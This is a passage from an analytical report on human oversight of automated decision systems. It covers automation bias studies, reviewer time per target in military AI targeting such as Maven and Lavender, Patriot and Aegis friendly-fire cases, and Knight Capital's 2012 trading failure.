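If a pathologist first estimates 40 per cent, sees the AI's estimate of 60 and settles on 50, she has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 that she adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite research that found a usual weight of about 0.3, and a study of family doctors assessing cancer risk that found 0.54. The experts in their own study gave the AI almost as much weight as their own first estimates, though the more experienced ones relied on it less.

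Giving advice a high weight is a mistake only if the advice isn't accurate enough to justify it. In the example, moving from 40 to 50 halves the error if the true figure is 60, but creates an error of 10 if the true figure is 40.

### Shorter looks and higher stakes

Time pressure seems to make people rely more on software, but there is weaker evidence that it makes them miss more of its mistakes. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people compared pairs of faces that disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. They answered, saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system, and answered again. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

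The system helped most when people had the least time to look, but when it was wrong, people's accuracy fell at all three speeds. Each participant saw only two system errors at each speed, so the experiment is a weak test of whether having less time made people miss more of them. People with the system's help did worse on average than the system alone.

Rosbach and colleagues had experts assess half of the images under a time limit. Under the limit, experts were no more likely to abandon correct estimates, but they made larger errors when they did. They also gave the AI more weight. By contrast, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, describes research in which participants were more likely to accept AI recommendations when they had more time.

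Higher stakes don't necessarily make people better reviewers, either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake deliberated for longer but tended to defer to wrong AI advice more often.

A likely reason for the mixed results is that extra time helps only when people can use it to examine the original material. In the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, the photographs disappeared before participants saw the system's answer, so participants could not look at them again. An extra minute is of little use to a reviewer who has the system's label but not the original image.

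### When a reviewer raises total error

Whether a human in the loop makes a system safer depends on how many right recommendations the reviewer overrides for each wrong one she corrects.

Let *a* be the share of recommendations that are right. Let *c* be the share of wrong ones that the reviewer corrects, and *r* the share of right ones that she turns into mistakes. Without her, the error rate is 1 − *a*. With her, it is

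(1 − *a*)(1 − *c*) + *ar*.

She lowers total error only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *ar*. Suppose she corrects 60 per cent of wrong recommendations and changes 4 per cent of right ones to wrong ones, roughly as participants in the 2026 face-matching experiment did. The table shows what happens to 1,000 recommendations from a weaker and a stronger machine.

| | Machine right 80% of the time | Machine right 95% of the time |
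|---|---|---|
| Mistakes without review | 200 | 50 |
| Mistakes she corrects | 120 | 30 |
| Right recommendations she spoils | 32 | 38 |
| Mistakes after review | 112 | 58 |

She nearly halves the weaker machine's mistakes but adds eight to the stronger machine's. She would break even with a machine that is right almost 94 per cent of the time. With a more accurate machine, she would have to become more selective to be of use. Some evidence suggests that people do the reverse. A review that Kahn and colleagues quote found more automation bias when software was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

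Total error counts all mistakes as equally bad, though. Suppose all 1,000 recommendations are to strike a target, and rejecting one means holding fire. With the stronger machine, the reviewer cuts wrongful strikes from 50 to 20 but also blocks 38 justified ones. If a wrongful strike is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a missed target, she is worth having despite the higher total. A human in the loop may therefore protect civilians while making the system less accurate, so a claim that she makes it safer is unclear unless it specifies which mistakes she reduces.

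*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest survey of experiments, fits this pattern. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, the usual unit for comparing tests with different scoring. But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than either the person or the AI working alone, whichever was better.

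The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, adding the AI improved their results by 0.46, but when the AI did, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from a single set of experiments.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
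| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

These findings suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the software is wrong. The people judging hotel reviews did little better than chance, and could not know which of the AI's verdicts to overrule.

The experiments in this survey predate current AI models, which are more accurate on many tasks. Better models could put more tasks in the first row, where a reviewer lowers accuracy. But the survey covered only tasks that researchers had chosen and that people and machines could each do alone. People and machines working together also did worse at choosing between fixed options than at creating something, such as a text or an image. On the creative tasks, the combination came out slightly ahead, though not by a statistically reliable margin. An officer who corrects a draft plan may do better than one who only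 accepts or rejects it.

A designer can also give people only some of the cases. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested this in an online experiment in which people judged whether statements were true. An AI estimated the probability that each statement was true. When the AI was confident, people who saw its estimate were less accurate than the AI alone, mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. They also put in less effort, though this did little harm. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's estimates for those uncertain cases had almost no further benefit.

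This arrangement resembles the two thresholds that card issuers use, and it depends on the model's scores matching real frequencies. In the blackout example, the model still gave convoys without headlights a score of 0.8, although only 16 per cent of them were military. If a rule automated confident cases, the reviewer would not see such mistakes.

In some military tasks, people already leave control to the machine. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, reports that F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Kahn concludes that putting a person in front of a machine can create a false sense of security. The example supports this conclusion for a task that engineers can specify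 and test thousands of times, but deciding whether a building is still a barracks is much harder to test this way.

### Overrides in business

Companies often learn later what the right answer was, so they can measure whether overrides help. In a 2009 field study, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues compared more than 60,000 sales forecasts with the outcomes at four companies. Planners had adjusted many of the software's forecasts by hand. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Lowering a forecast was also more likely to improve it than raising it.

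A planner who makes a large change to a forecast probably knows something specific, such as that a big customer has cancelled. Small changes are more likely to be tinkering, and raised forecasts may reflect hope. A company could therefore ask staff to give a reason for each override and to avoid small changes. Similarly, a shop manager who has heard about a local festival has a specific reason to order more umbrellas than the stocking software recommends, but if she overrides it every week on a hunch, she will probably do worse than the software. The forecasts in this study came from conventional statistical software, so the exact results may not carry over to machine learning.

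Overrides of pricing and fraud decisions are harder to evaluate because they change which outcome the company sees. If software sets a price of 10 euros and a manager cuts it to 8 and sells 100 units, nobody knows how many would have sold at 10. The company can find out by using the manager's price in some comparable shops and the software's in others. Bank customers complain about missed frauds more reliably than about blocked payments, so a bank that judged its investigators by complaints alone would favour those who block too much.

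### Practice with known outcomes

Seeing outcomes may also help people learn when to overrule software. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 74 papers surveyed by Vaccaro and colleagues. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The typical experiment had one session, about 30 trials and no practice, so participants had little chance to find out where the AI was weak.

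In the experiments without such feedback, people and AI together tended to do worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.17 standard deviations. With feedback they did slightly better, by 0.12, though the true difference could be zero. The contrast was clearer in experiments where the AI also explained its answers. In those experiments, the combination did better by 0.30 with feedback and worse by 0.31 without it, possibly because a plausible explanation can mislead people who have never seen the AI fail.

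Berger and colleagues call their result tentative because it comes from comparing different experiments, and none of the 74 papers varied only the feedback. Still, it suggests more specific training than a general course on AI. Analysts could practise on old cases with the software they will use, and be told after each one whether they and the software were right.

Whether people judge a case before or after seeing the AI's recommendation also matters. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, published in September 2026, reports a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers were less swayed by misleading advice when they judged first. However, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* reports an earlier finding that, under time pressure, people who saw the AI's recommendation first answered faster and about as accurately.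 A headquarters could have people judge first only in cases where a mistake would be hard to undo.

### From survey tasks to operations

The direction of these findings probably applies to military work better than the percentages do. Most of the experiments asked people to answer before they saw any advice. An analyst using Maven usually sees the software's label first and has no earlier answer to defend, so she may accept more wrong labels than the cadets did.

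The advice was also wrong far more often than most operational software would be. In the aircraft and drone experiments, it was either right about half the time or unrelated to the truth. An operator whose software is wrong once in a hundred cases may stop looking for mistakes. But she will also work with the same software for months, and may learn that it confuses lorries with launchers, which nobody could learn in ten rounds of an experiment.

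Participants were mostly students or members of the public, working alone and in no danger. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military identification and call for tests with military, police and medical staff. Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with sergeants, mid-career officers and teams. Teammates can catch a mistake that one reviewer misses, but they can also defer to her because they assume she has checked.

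Soldiers' opinions of AI are a poor substitute for such tests. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, several participants wrote that they did not trust the morals of a computer. One nevertheless called the system "useful for intel". Someone who would never let a robot decide whom to sacrifice may still accept its identification of a truck as a launcher, and then base the moral decision on it.

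Kahn and colleagues also could not use the aircraft experiment to measure how often people overlook something because the software raised no alert, since participants in rounds without advice could not revise their answers. For an analyst who works from a list of detections, such oversights may be the more common mistake.

Finally, participants were free to disagree with the machine, while an operator may have orders to accept its output. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures can require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. If a unit must accept every identification with a score above 0.9, an operator who would have caught a mistake will still pass it on.

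## How much time review gets when machines set the pace

An operator who is free to reject a wrong identification still needs time to notice that it is wrong. If *n* reviewers are on duty for a period *T*, they have *nT* of working time between them. Dividing this by the number of items *N* that arrive in the period gives the most time they can spend on each one, on average:

*t* = *nT* / *N*.

A day has 86,400 seconds, so a single reviewer who never took a break would have 86 seconds per target at 1,000 targets a day and 17 seconds at 5,000.

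| Targets a day | One reviewer on duty | Ten on duty | Ten on duty, two people check each target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.4 minutes | 2.4 hours | 72 minutes per check |
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 14.4 minutes | 7.2 minutes per check |
| 5,000 | 17 seconds | 2.9 minutes | 86 seconds per check |

Keeping ten people on duty round the clock takes at least 30 people on eight-hour shifts. Meals, handovers and questions from colleagues reduce these review times.

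Reviewers can spend more time on harder targets. At 5,000 targets a day, ten reviewers could spend half an hour on each of the hardest 5 per cent and still have 87 seconds for each of the others. But they would have to recognise the hard cases almost at once, and some of those look easy, such as a clinic that the database still lists as a barracks.

### When targets arrive faster than people can check them

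If a proper check takes five minutes, ten reviewers working around the clock can complete 2,880 checks a day. If 5,000 targets arrive in a day, 2,120 are still waiting at midnight, and the last of them will wait almost 18 hours. A mobile launcher will probably have moved by then. To avoid the queue, the reviewers can cut each check to 2.9 minutes or leave 42 per cent of the targets unchecked.

When there are too few reviewers to check every target, a system that needs human approval to strike (human in the loop) misses some targets, while one that strikes unless a human stops it (human on the loop) carries out some strikes unchecked.

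Queues also form when there are enough reviewers on average, because targets tend to arrive in bursts. In a standard queueing model with one reviewer, random arrivals and checks of varying length, the average wait before a check begins is

*s* × *u* / (1 − *u*),

where *s* is the average length of a check and *u* is the share of the reviewer's time that is taken up. With five-minute checks, the wait is 20 minutes if she is busy 80 per cent of the time and 95 minutes if she is busy 95 per cent of the time. A headquarters that has just enough reviewers for an average day will therefore put them under the most pressure to hurry during an attack.

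### Maven's capacity and the strikes on Iran

Manson gives the figures of 1,000 and 5,000 targets a day for Maven before and after it acquired language models. According to Hvylya's summary of an extract from her book, American forces hit fewer than 100 targets a day before they had Maven's computer vision, and the later figures also refer to targets hit. *Point, click, destroy*, a magazine review of the book, attributes the 5,000 figure to one official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and describes it as the number of targets the United States could identify and hit in a day.

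The second reading is more likely, because the reported strike counts from the 2026 war against Iran are far lower. American forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A CSIS estimate reported by Newsmax says the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House total of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. At that rate, ten reviewers on duty around the clock would have had about 42 minutes for each target struck.

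These calculations illustrate a constraint but do not measure how long anyone spent on a target, and they are especially misleading for the first day. US Central Command keeps a list of targets that the military has compiled over decades and that its lawyers scrutinise. Former officials told Albergotti that reviewers look at such targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Some of the first 1,000 targets may therefore have had many hours of review spread over years. Manson told Hendrix that the first-day total "doesn't have to be because of AI".

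Even with early preparation, time still limits the last check. If ten people working around the clock recheck 1,000 targets in a day, each target gets 14.4 minutes of one person's time. The check matters because a building's use can change after it goes on a target list, as happened with the school at Minab. Preparation helps least with moving and newly discovered targets, and Albergotti's sources say the military mostly uses AI for those.

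Strike counts can understate the reviewers' work because they omit the candidates that reviewers rejected. If only one candidate in ten became a strike, 340 strikes a day would mean 3,400 candidates, and the 42 minutes would shrink to about four. The public figures do not include the actual ratio. Maven can also add to the workload during a campaign because, Klare reports, it can process damage assessments after a strike and produce a new target list within minutes.

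According to GZERO Media, Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. His clicks alone do not show whether he had stopped checking. But even if he was right to trust the software, he could not have explained to a commander why it had flagged a particular target.

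Manson told Hendrix that Maven's developers counted six points in their decision process where a person was involved. In her reporting from 2023 and 2024, computers were replacing people at three of these points, and the person's role was becoming supervisory at another. The commander still made the final decision to strike, but there were fewer people before him to see the target and notice a mistake.

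### Lavender and the Gospel

The most detailed claims about short human reviews concern Israel's war in Gaza, where the military has used two systems to find targets. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender scores people on their suspected links to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

Israeli officers have described how such scoring works. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the organisation believes was Lavender or a tool based on the same technology. Engineers give the tool data on people the military already suspects and on many others whose status is unknown, and it looks for people who resemble the suspects. A 2021 book by the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, suggests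 that sharing a chat group with a suspect or repeatedly changing phones could count against someone. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that civilians who have fled their homes may also change phones and addresses often.

In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock describes a system that scores everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100. Officers reportedly choose the score above which the military can treat a person as a target. Lowering this threshold produces more names, which leaves less time to review each one unless the army adds reviewers. An intelligence officer quoted by Ynetnews said superiors constantly pressed his unit for more targets.

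The best-known figure for the Gospel comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, who said that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 in one day during the May 2021 operation. He was counting suggested targets, not strikes. With ten reviewers on duty around the clock, each of 100 targets a day could get almost two and a half hours of review, so this output alone would not force anyone to rush.

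The claim of 20-second checks concerns Lavender and comes from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on accounts from six intelligence officers. They said that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. One officer spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure that the person was male, according to a passage quoted by Longreads (2024). Officers did not have to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or examine the raw intelligence, according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. A source identified as B., quoted by Common Dreams, also spoke of "just a few seconds", though he recalled fuller checks at the start. The Conversation cites a separate Middle East Eye report in which an Israeli intelligence source said that human review of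 every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

Sources in the same investigation said that the intelligence unit had checked a random sample of Lavender's identifications and found about 90 per cent correct before the army approved widespread use. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on it by mistake. No independent body has audited the figure, and it depends on how broadly the unit defined a militant. Checking that a target is male would remove women from the list but not the men the software had wrongly marked.

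If the officers' account is right, the army could have required longer checks and assigned more people to do them, even with 37,000 names. At 20 seconds each, ten people on duty at all times could check all the names in less than a day. At 20 minutes each, 50 people on duty at all times would need about ten days. Finding enough qualified analysts in wartime would be hard, and each strike also needs work on the target's location and likely civilian deaths.

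The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants whom the army could attack. It said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that commanders assess the expected civilian harm of each strike. In June 2024 the IDF similarly said that analysts had to investigate the Gospel's suggestions and get an authorised officer's approval.

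The IDF also denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. This is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 presentation, unless the military had dropped the tool or was using "predict" in a narrow sense. The two sides may both be telling the truth about the length of the checks, because the IDF describes its rules and the officers describe what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) finds the accounts partly compatible and asks whether anyone vets a target again before it reaches the strike team. If someone does, the 20 seconds were only one stage of the review.

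In many cases, the military would have had time for another stage of review. A tool called "Where's Daddy?" reportedly alerts operators when a marked person arrives somewhere, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm other technical details. Operators may have to act quickly after an alert, but analysts could have checked the person's identity days earlier.

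*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, judges that Israel's use of these tools has been more about speed than accuracy. It adds that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports without access to the systems.

Later reporting has added detail but no audit. The documentary *Naza*, which won a prize at the Venice film festival in September 2026, presents soldiers' accounts of the army's methods. One of its directors, Yuval Abraham, wrote the 2024 Lavender investigation, so the film is not an independent check on it. In December 2026 TRT Haber, part of Turkey's state broadcaster, relayed a new investigation by +972 and Local Call in *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*. According to this report, when the head of the military told the cabinet that his forces had struck 1,500 targets in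 48 hours, Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. By the 35th day the military had announced 15,000 strikes, or about 430 a day.

The report also claims that the military recorded as a terrorist everyone who died after the software marked them. If that is true, wrongful killings would appear in the records as correct identifications, and the military could not use those records to find out how often Lavender was wrong. TRT Haber is openly hostile to Israel, and its account needs corroboration.

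Another disputed figure concerns Tzayad, a digital command system that the Israeli company Elbit maintains for the army. Forbes BiH's *Izraelski sistem identifikovao 850.000 navodnih meta u dvije godine rata* relays a Guardian report that an Elbit executive's presentation listed 850,000 "real-time intelligence targets" on all fronts between October 2023 and the end of 2025, or more than 1,000 a day. Elbit later said the number covered general system activity, not actual enemy targets. The presentation also listed more than 46,000 joint strikes based on real-time intelligence, about 56 a day.

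Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, responded that no one could thoroughly assess 1,000 targets a day, and that even 50 a day is difficult. If he was assuming a team of ten on duty around the clock, 50 a day would allow nearly five person-hours per target. Spending the same time on each of 1,000 targets a day would require 200 people on duty around the clock.

### Whether faster preparation leaves more time for judgement

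Military leaders argue that AI can improve decisions as well as speed them up. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI tools help leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The IDF's *The Future is Here* makes a similar claim about Israel's systems, which it says organise information for commanders without replacing them. This is plausible, because staff who no longer have to copy coordinates between systems could spend the time saved checking whether a building is still a barracks.

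How much time reviewers have for each target depends on staffing and the number of targets. In a hypothetical headquarters, 20 people work eight hours each, or 160 hours in total. Preparing a target took 3.5 hours of staff time before the headquarters had the software, and now takes half an hour.

| | Staff | Targets a day | Staff time per target | Preparation | Left for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
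| Before the software | 20 | 40 | 4 hours | 3.5 hours | 30 minutes |
| With it, no other change | 20 | 40 | 4 hours | 30 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| Half the staff | 10 | 40 | 2 hours | 30 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| Four times the targets | 20 | 160 | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Six times the targets | 20 | 240 | 40 minutes | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Half the staff, four times the targets | 10 | 160 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | None |

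The software frees time for judgement only if it cuts preparation time per target by more than the headquarters cuts staff time per target. In this example, the benefit disappears once the same staff handle four times as many targets.

The closest thing to a real test is the 18th Airborne Corps's claim that its cell of about 20 people matched the 2003 cell of more than 2,000. Probasco (2024) reports the claim in *Building the Tech Coalition*. She interviewed members of the corps, officials and contractors, and her team watched an exercise in June 2023. If "matched" means that the smaller cell handled as many targets in the same time, staff time per target fell by about 99 per cent.

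Even if Maven did all the preparation, each target could have received more review than in 2003 only if the earlier staff spent less than 1 per cent of their time on review, equal to the work of fewer than 20 of the 2,000 people. This is possible, since many of them probably gathered and moved data. But if they spent 3 per cent of their time on analysis, as Cukor estimated for his own people, that would equal the work of 60 people, three times the size of the later cell. On this comparison, review time per target more likely fell than rose.

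Probasco leaves out the details of the system because it is still in use, so readers cannot tell how she or the Army measured performance. She does report that General Erik Kurilla, who led the corps and later Central Command, judged the project's progress by the efficiency of targeting. A team judged this way has a reason to use saved time for more targets. Army leaders also hope that firing units will make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, where choosing and dismissing a target both count as decisions. If a cell of 20 people made all these decisions and did no other work, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Some dismissals would take less time, such as when a box on the screen plainly surrounds a bus.

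According to the Elbit presentation, Tzayad cut the time needed to provide fire support from 40–50 minutes to between one and seven. Artillery that responds in five minutes instead of 45 may save soldiers under fire, but everything that happens after their request, including any review, has to fit into those five minutes. If the software had saved 40 minutes of preparation and the army had used half of that time for review, the response would take more than 20 minutes.

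In Georgia Tech's article, Lindsay gives a reason saved time tends to disappear. When forces can see farther and strike faster, their headquarters have much more information to process. Software handles some of that work, but better sensors also detect more objects that somebody has to judge.

No public figures for Maven, Lavender or Tzayad show that review time per target has increased. They also don't prove that it has fallen everywhere, since armies rarely publish how many reviewers are on duty. Manson says the US military would have to disclose how long it takes over each decision and how many sources it uses to vet each target. It may already have much of this information, because people familiar with Maven told her that the system tags every piece of data so that investigators can trace it later. An auditor who had the times at which a reviewer opened and approved each target could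 calculate review time directly and see whether it drops on the busiest days.

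## Act: supervising systems that execute faster than people can respond

A reviewer who has to approve each target can hold up a strike by doing nothing. If the system acts by itself and she can only stop it, doing nothing lets it continue. To prevent a mistake, she must notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide to intervene and operate the control. The system then needs a moment to respond. Let these five times be *t*₁ to *t*₅, and let *T* be the time between the first visible sign of trouble and damage that nobody can undo. The stop control works only if

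*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ + *t*₄ + *t*₅ < *T*.

Suppose an air-defence missile needs 40 seconds to reach an aircraft that the software has wrongly classed as hostile. The officer takes 15 seconds to notice that the track looks odd, 20 to compare it with another radar, 5 to decide and 2 to press the abort button, and the missile takes 1 second to destroy itself. The total is 43 seconds, so the abort comes too late. A better button could save her 2 seconds at most, which isn't enough. Showing the other radar's track on the same screen might save her 10 seconds, which would be enough.

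Some damage builds up gradually, with no single deadline for stopping it. A trading program that loses $10,000 a second costs its owner $600,000 if staff take a minute to stop it and $18 million if they take half an hour. An automatic limit can act sooner than any person, but only on something its designers thought to measure.

### Why attention and skill fade

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is one of the fullest accounts of supervising such a system. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked for more than 35 years on Patriot, the Army's air and missile defence system. An Army general asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are very poor at watching a machine that nearly always works. They stop making checks because the checks never find anything. When something does go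 wrong, they are slow to notice and take over, and over time they lose the skills they would need.

Crews can hardly learn to handle software failures on the job, because the failures are so rare. A crew that handles two engagements a week, using software that gets one in 1,000 wrong, will see an error about once every ten years. If engineers make the software ten times more reliable, the interval grows to about a century, and the crew on duty when it fails will almost certainly have never seen it fail before. Simulators can help, but Hawley points out that extreme situations, the ones that need a skilled person, are the hardest to simulate.

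Drivers lose attention in the same way. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes an email from Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who tested the company's Autopilot driver-assistance software in 2016. He drove past his exits because he was absorbed in calls and emails, though he knew this was not a recommended use. Within weeks, another driver died when Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts.

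Even a crew that notices a problem may not understand it in time. In 2009, ice on an Air France airliner over the Atlantic led to inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots then stalled the aircraft. The computer issued a stall warning, but it came among so many other alerts that the pilots did not recognise the stall, and the aircraft crashed.

### Patriot and Aegis

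Patriot and Aegis, the US Navy's ship-based air-defence system, both track aircraft and missiles by radar, can identify them automatically, and guide missiles towards them. Each has one setting in which a person must order every launch and another in which the system fires by itself unless a person stops it.

Hawley maps how Patriot operates onto Boyd's four steps. The radar detects and classifies an object while the crew add outside information (observe). The crew then judge whether the object is hostile and a valid target (orient). In semi-automatic mode, a person must authorise the launch, while in automatic mode the launch goes ahead unless someone halts it (decide). A person can still abort the missile in flight (act). In automatic mode, the crew still have to judge the target, but the system can launch before they finish.

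Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot covers lower, more crowded airspace, where mistaken identifications are more likely, and under the guidance at its introduction in 1984, crews were not to use automatic mode. They switched to it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles left them little time to respond. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give the flight time of one such missile, Iraq's Al Samoud, as three to four minutes, and a crew has less than that because the radar must first detect the missile and the interceptor must reach it. By 2002, automatic mode was the Army's default. Hawley had warned against this in a 1992 paper, but the Army did not act on it.

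During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet after the system classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so they had the batteries put their launchers on standby while staying in automatic mode.

Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. But in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at once, and the first available launcher did. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, and its seeker picked up a US Navy F-18 instead. The two shootdowns killed three airmen.

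The second look failed because it depended on the officer remembering which mode the batteries were in. Having a person in the loop did not guarantee safety either. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an engagement based on a wrong identification. Hawley concludes that an automated system operated by a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

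Besides training, the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, blamed poor friend-or-foe identification equipment and weak links between air-defence units. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas, eight of them successfully and the ninth probably so. Friendly aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,500 for each of those missiles. With so few missiles among so many friendly flights, a fatal misidentification on about one flight in 20,000 was enough to cause two shootdowns, which made up 18 per cent of Patriot's 11 engagements.

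Patriot officers had also trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had weakened, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Hawley adds that the Army cut training and used less experienced crews after 1991.

The Navy has relied more on its crews' judgement.

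| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Setting that fires without approval | Automatic engagement mode | "Auto-Special", for threats that meet preset criteria |
| Usual approach | Automatic by default before the 2003 war | Several sailors can identify a track themselves, even when software is doing so |
| Training | Drills and trust in the software | Warnings that equipment may be faulty; responsibility lies with the crew |
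| Wrongful shootdown | Two friendly aircraft in 2003, three dead | Iranian airliner in 1988, nearly 300 dead |

The USS Vincennes shot down the airliner while its crew were fighting Iranian vessels. The crew do not seem to have recognised Aegis's correct identification of the aircraft, and they reported that it was descending although the system showed it climbing. Relying on the crew's judgement did not help because they misread a system that was right.

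This comparison does not show which service's approach is safer, because each has few known failures and the two systems worked in different places against different threats. One Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues cite dates from 1991, so it is weak evidence of how the Vincennes crew had trained three years earlier. The manual told sailors to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and the contact does not give the correct identification signal. An airliner with a broken transponder would be in danger under that rule, whether a person or a program applied it.

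After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that crews often have no time to ask permission when a ballistic missile is coming, so the rule made Patriot almost useless. The Army later changed its training so that crews practise questioning the system's identifications. As of 2017, though, Hawley considered the training too short, and similar mistakes still occurred when tests departed from the script.

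### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a brokerage that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US stock-market regulator, explains how a program the firm had stopped using cost it more than $460 million.

The program, Power Peg, split a customer's order into many small ones and used a counter to stop when it had filled the original order. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, engineers moved the counter to another part of the code and did not retest the program. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the switch that had once started Power Peg. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On that server, the switch still started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter.

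| Time on 1 August 2012 | What happened | Why it continued |
|---|---|---|
| 8:01 | The system starts sending emails with the error "Power Peg disabled"; staff receive 97 before trading opens | Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them |
| 9:30 | The market opens, and the eighth server keeps sending orders for customers whose orders it has already filled | No control compared the orders going out with those coming in |
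| Soon after opening | Senior staff see large positions building up in one account | Their monitoring screen showed no limits, lagged behind events and could not block orders |
| During the search for the fault | Engineers remove the new code from the seven working servers | Orders on those servers now start Power Peg too |
| About 10:15 | Knight stops the orders | |

In about 45 minutes, Knight Capital's trading system made 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

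The emails gave staff 89 minutes to find the fault before it cost anything. After 9:30, no person could have kept the losses small. The account that held the unwanted shares had a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to an automatic stop. Positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so at that rate the account would have passed its limit before anyone could react.

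A quick human decision could still have saved most of the money. Knight was losing about $10 million a minute while its engineers left the system connected to the market and tried to diagnose the fault. To disconnect it first, they needed to know only that the orders were wrong, not why. Disconnecting it would also have interrupted service to customers, so staff needed to know beforehand who could order it and when, but Knight had no procedure for this.

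In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3 per cent of the loss, without admitting or denying the findings. According to SEC (2013), this was the first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access. Knight had received a warning in October 2011, when a system left running on test data lost it nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

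### From written rules to learned models

Patriot, Aegis and Knight's order router followed rules that engineers had written, so none of these failures involved machine learning. The time needed to stop a system and the way its supervisor's attention fades don't depend on how the system reaches its decisions. But a learned model can make a bad decision without any faulty line of code, so its supervisor may need longer to understand what is wrong. In Power Peg's case, retesting could have revealed the missing counter. A learned model might also identify aircraft more reliably than rules do, which would prevent some mistakes but leave crews with even less experience of failures.

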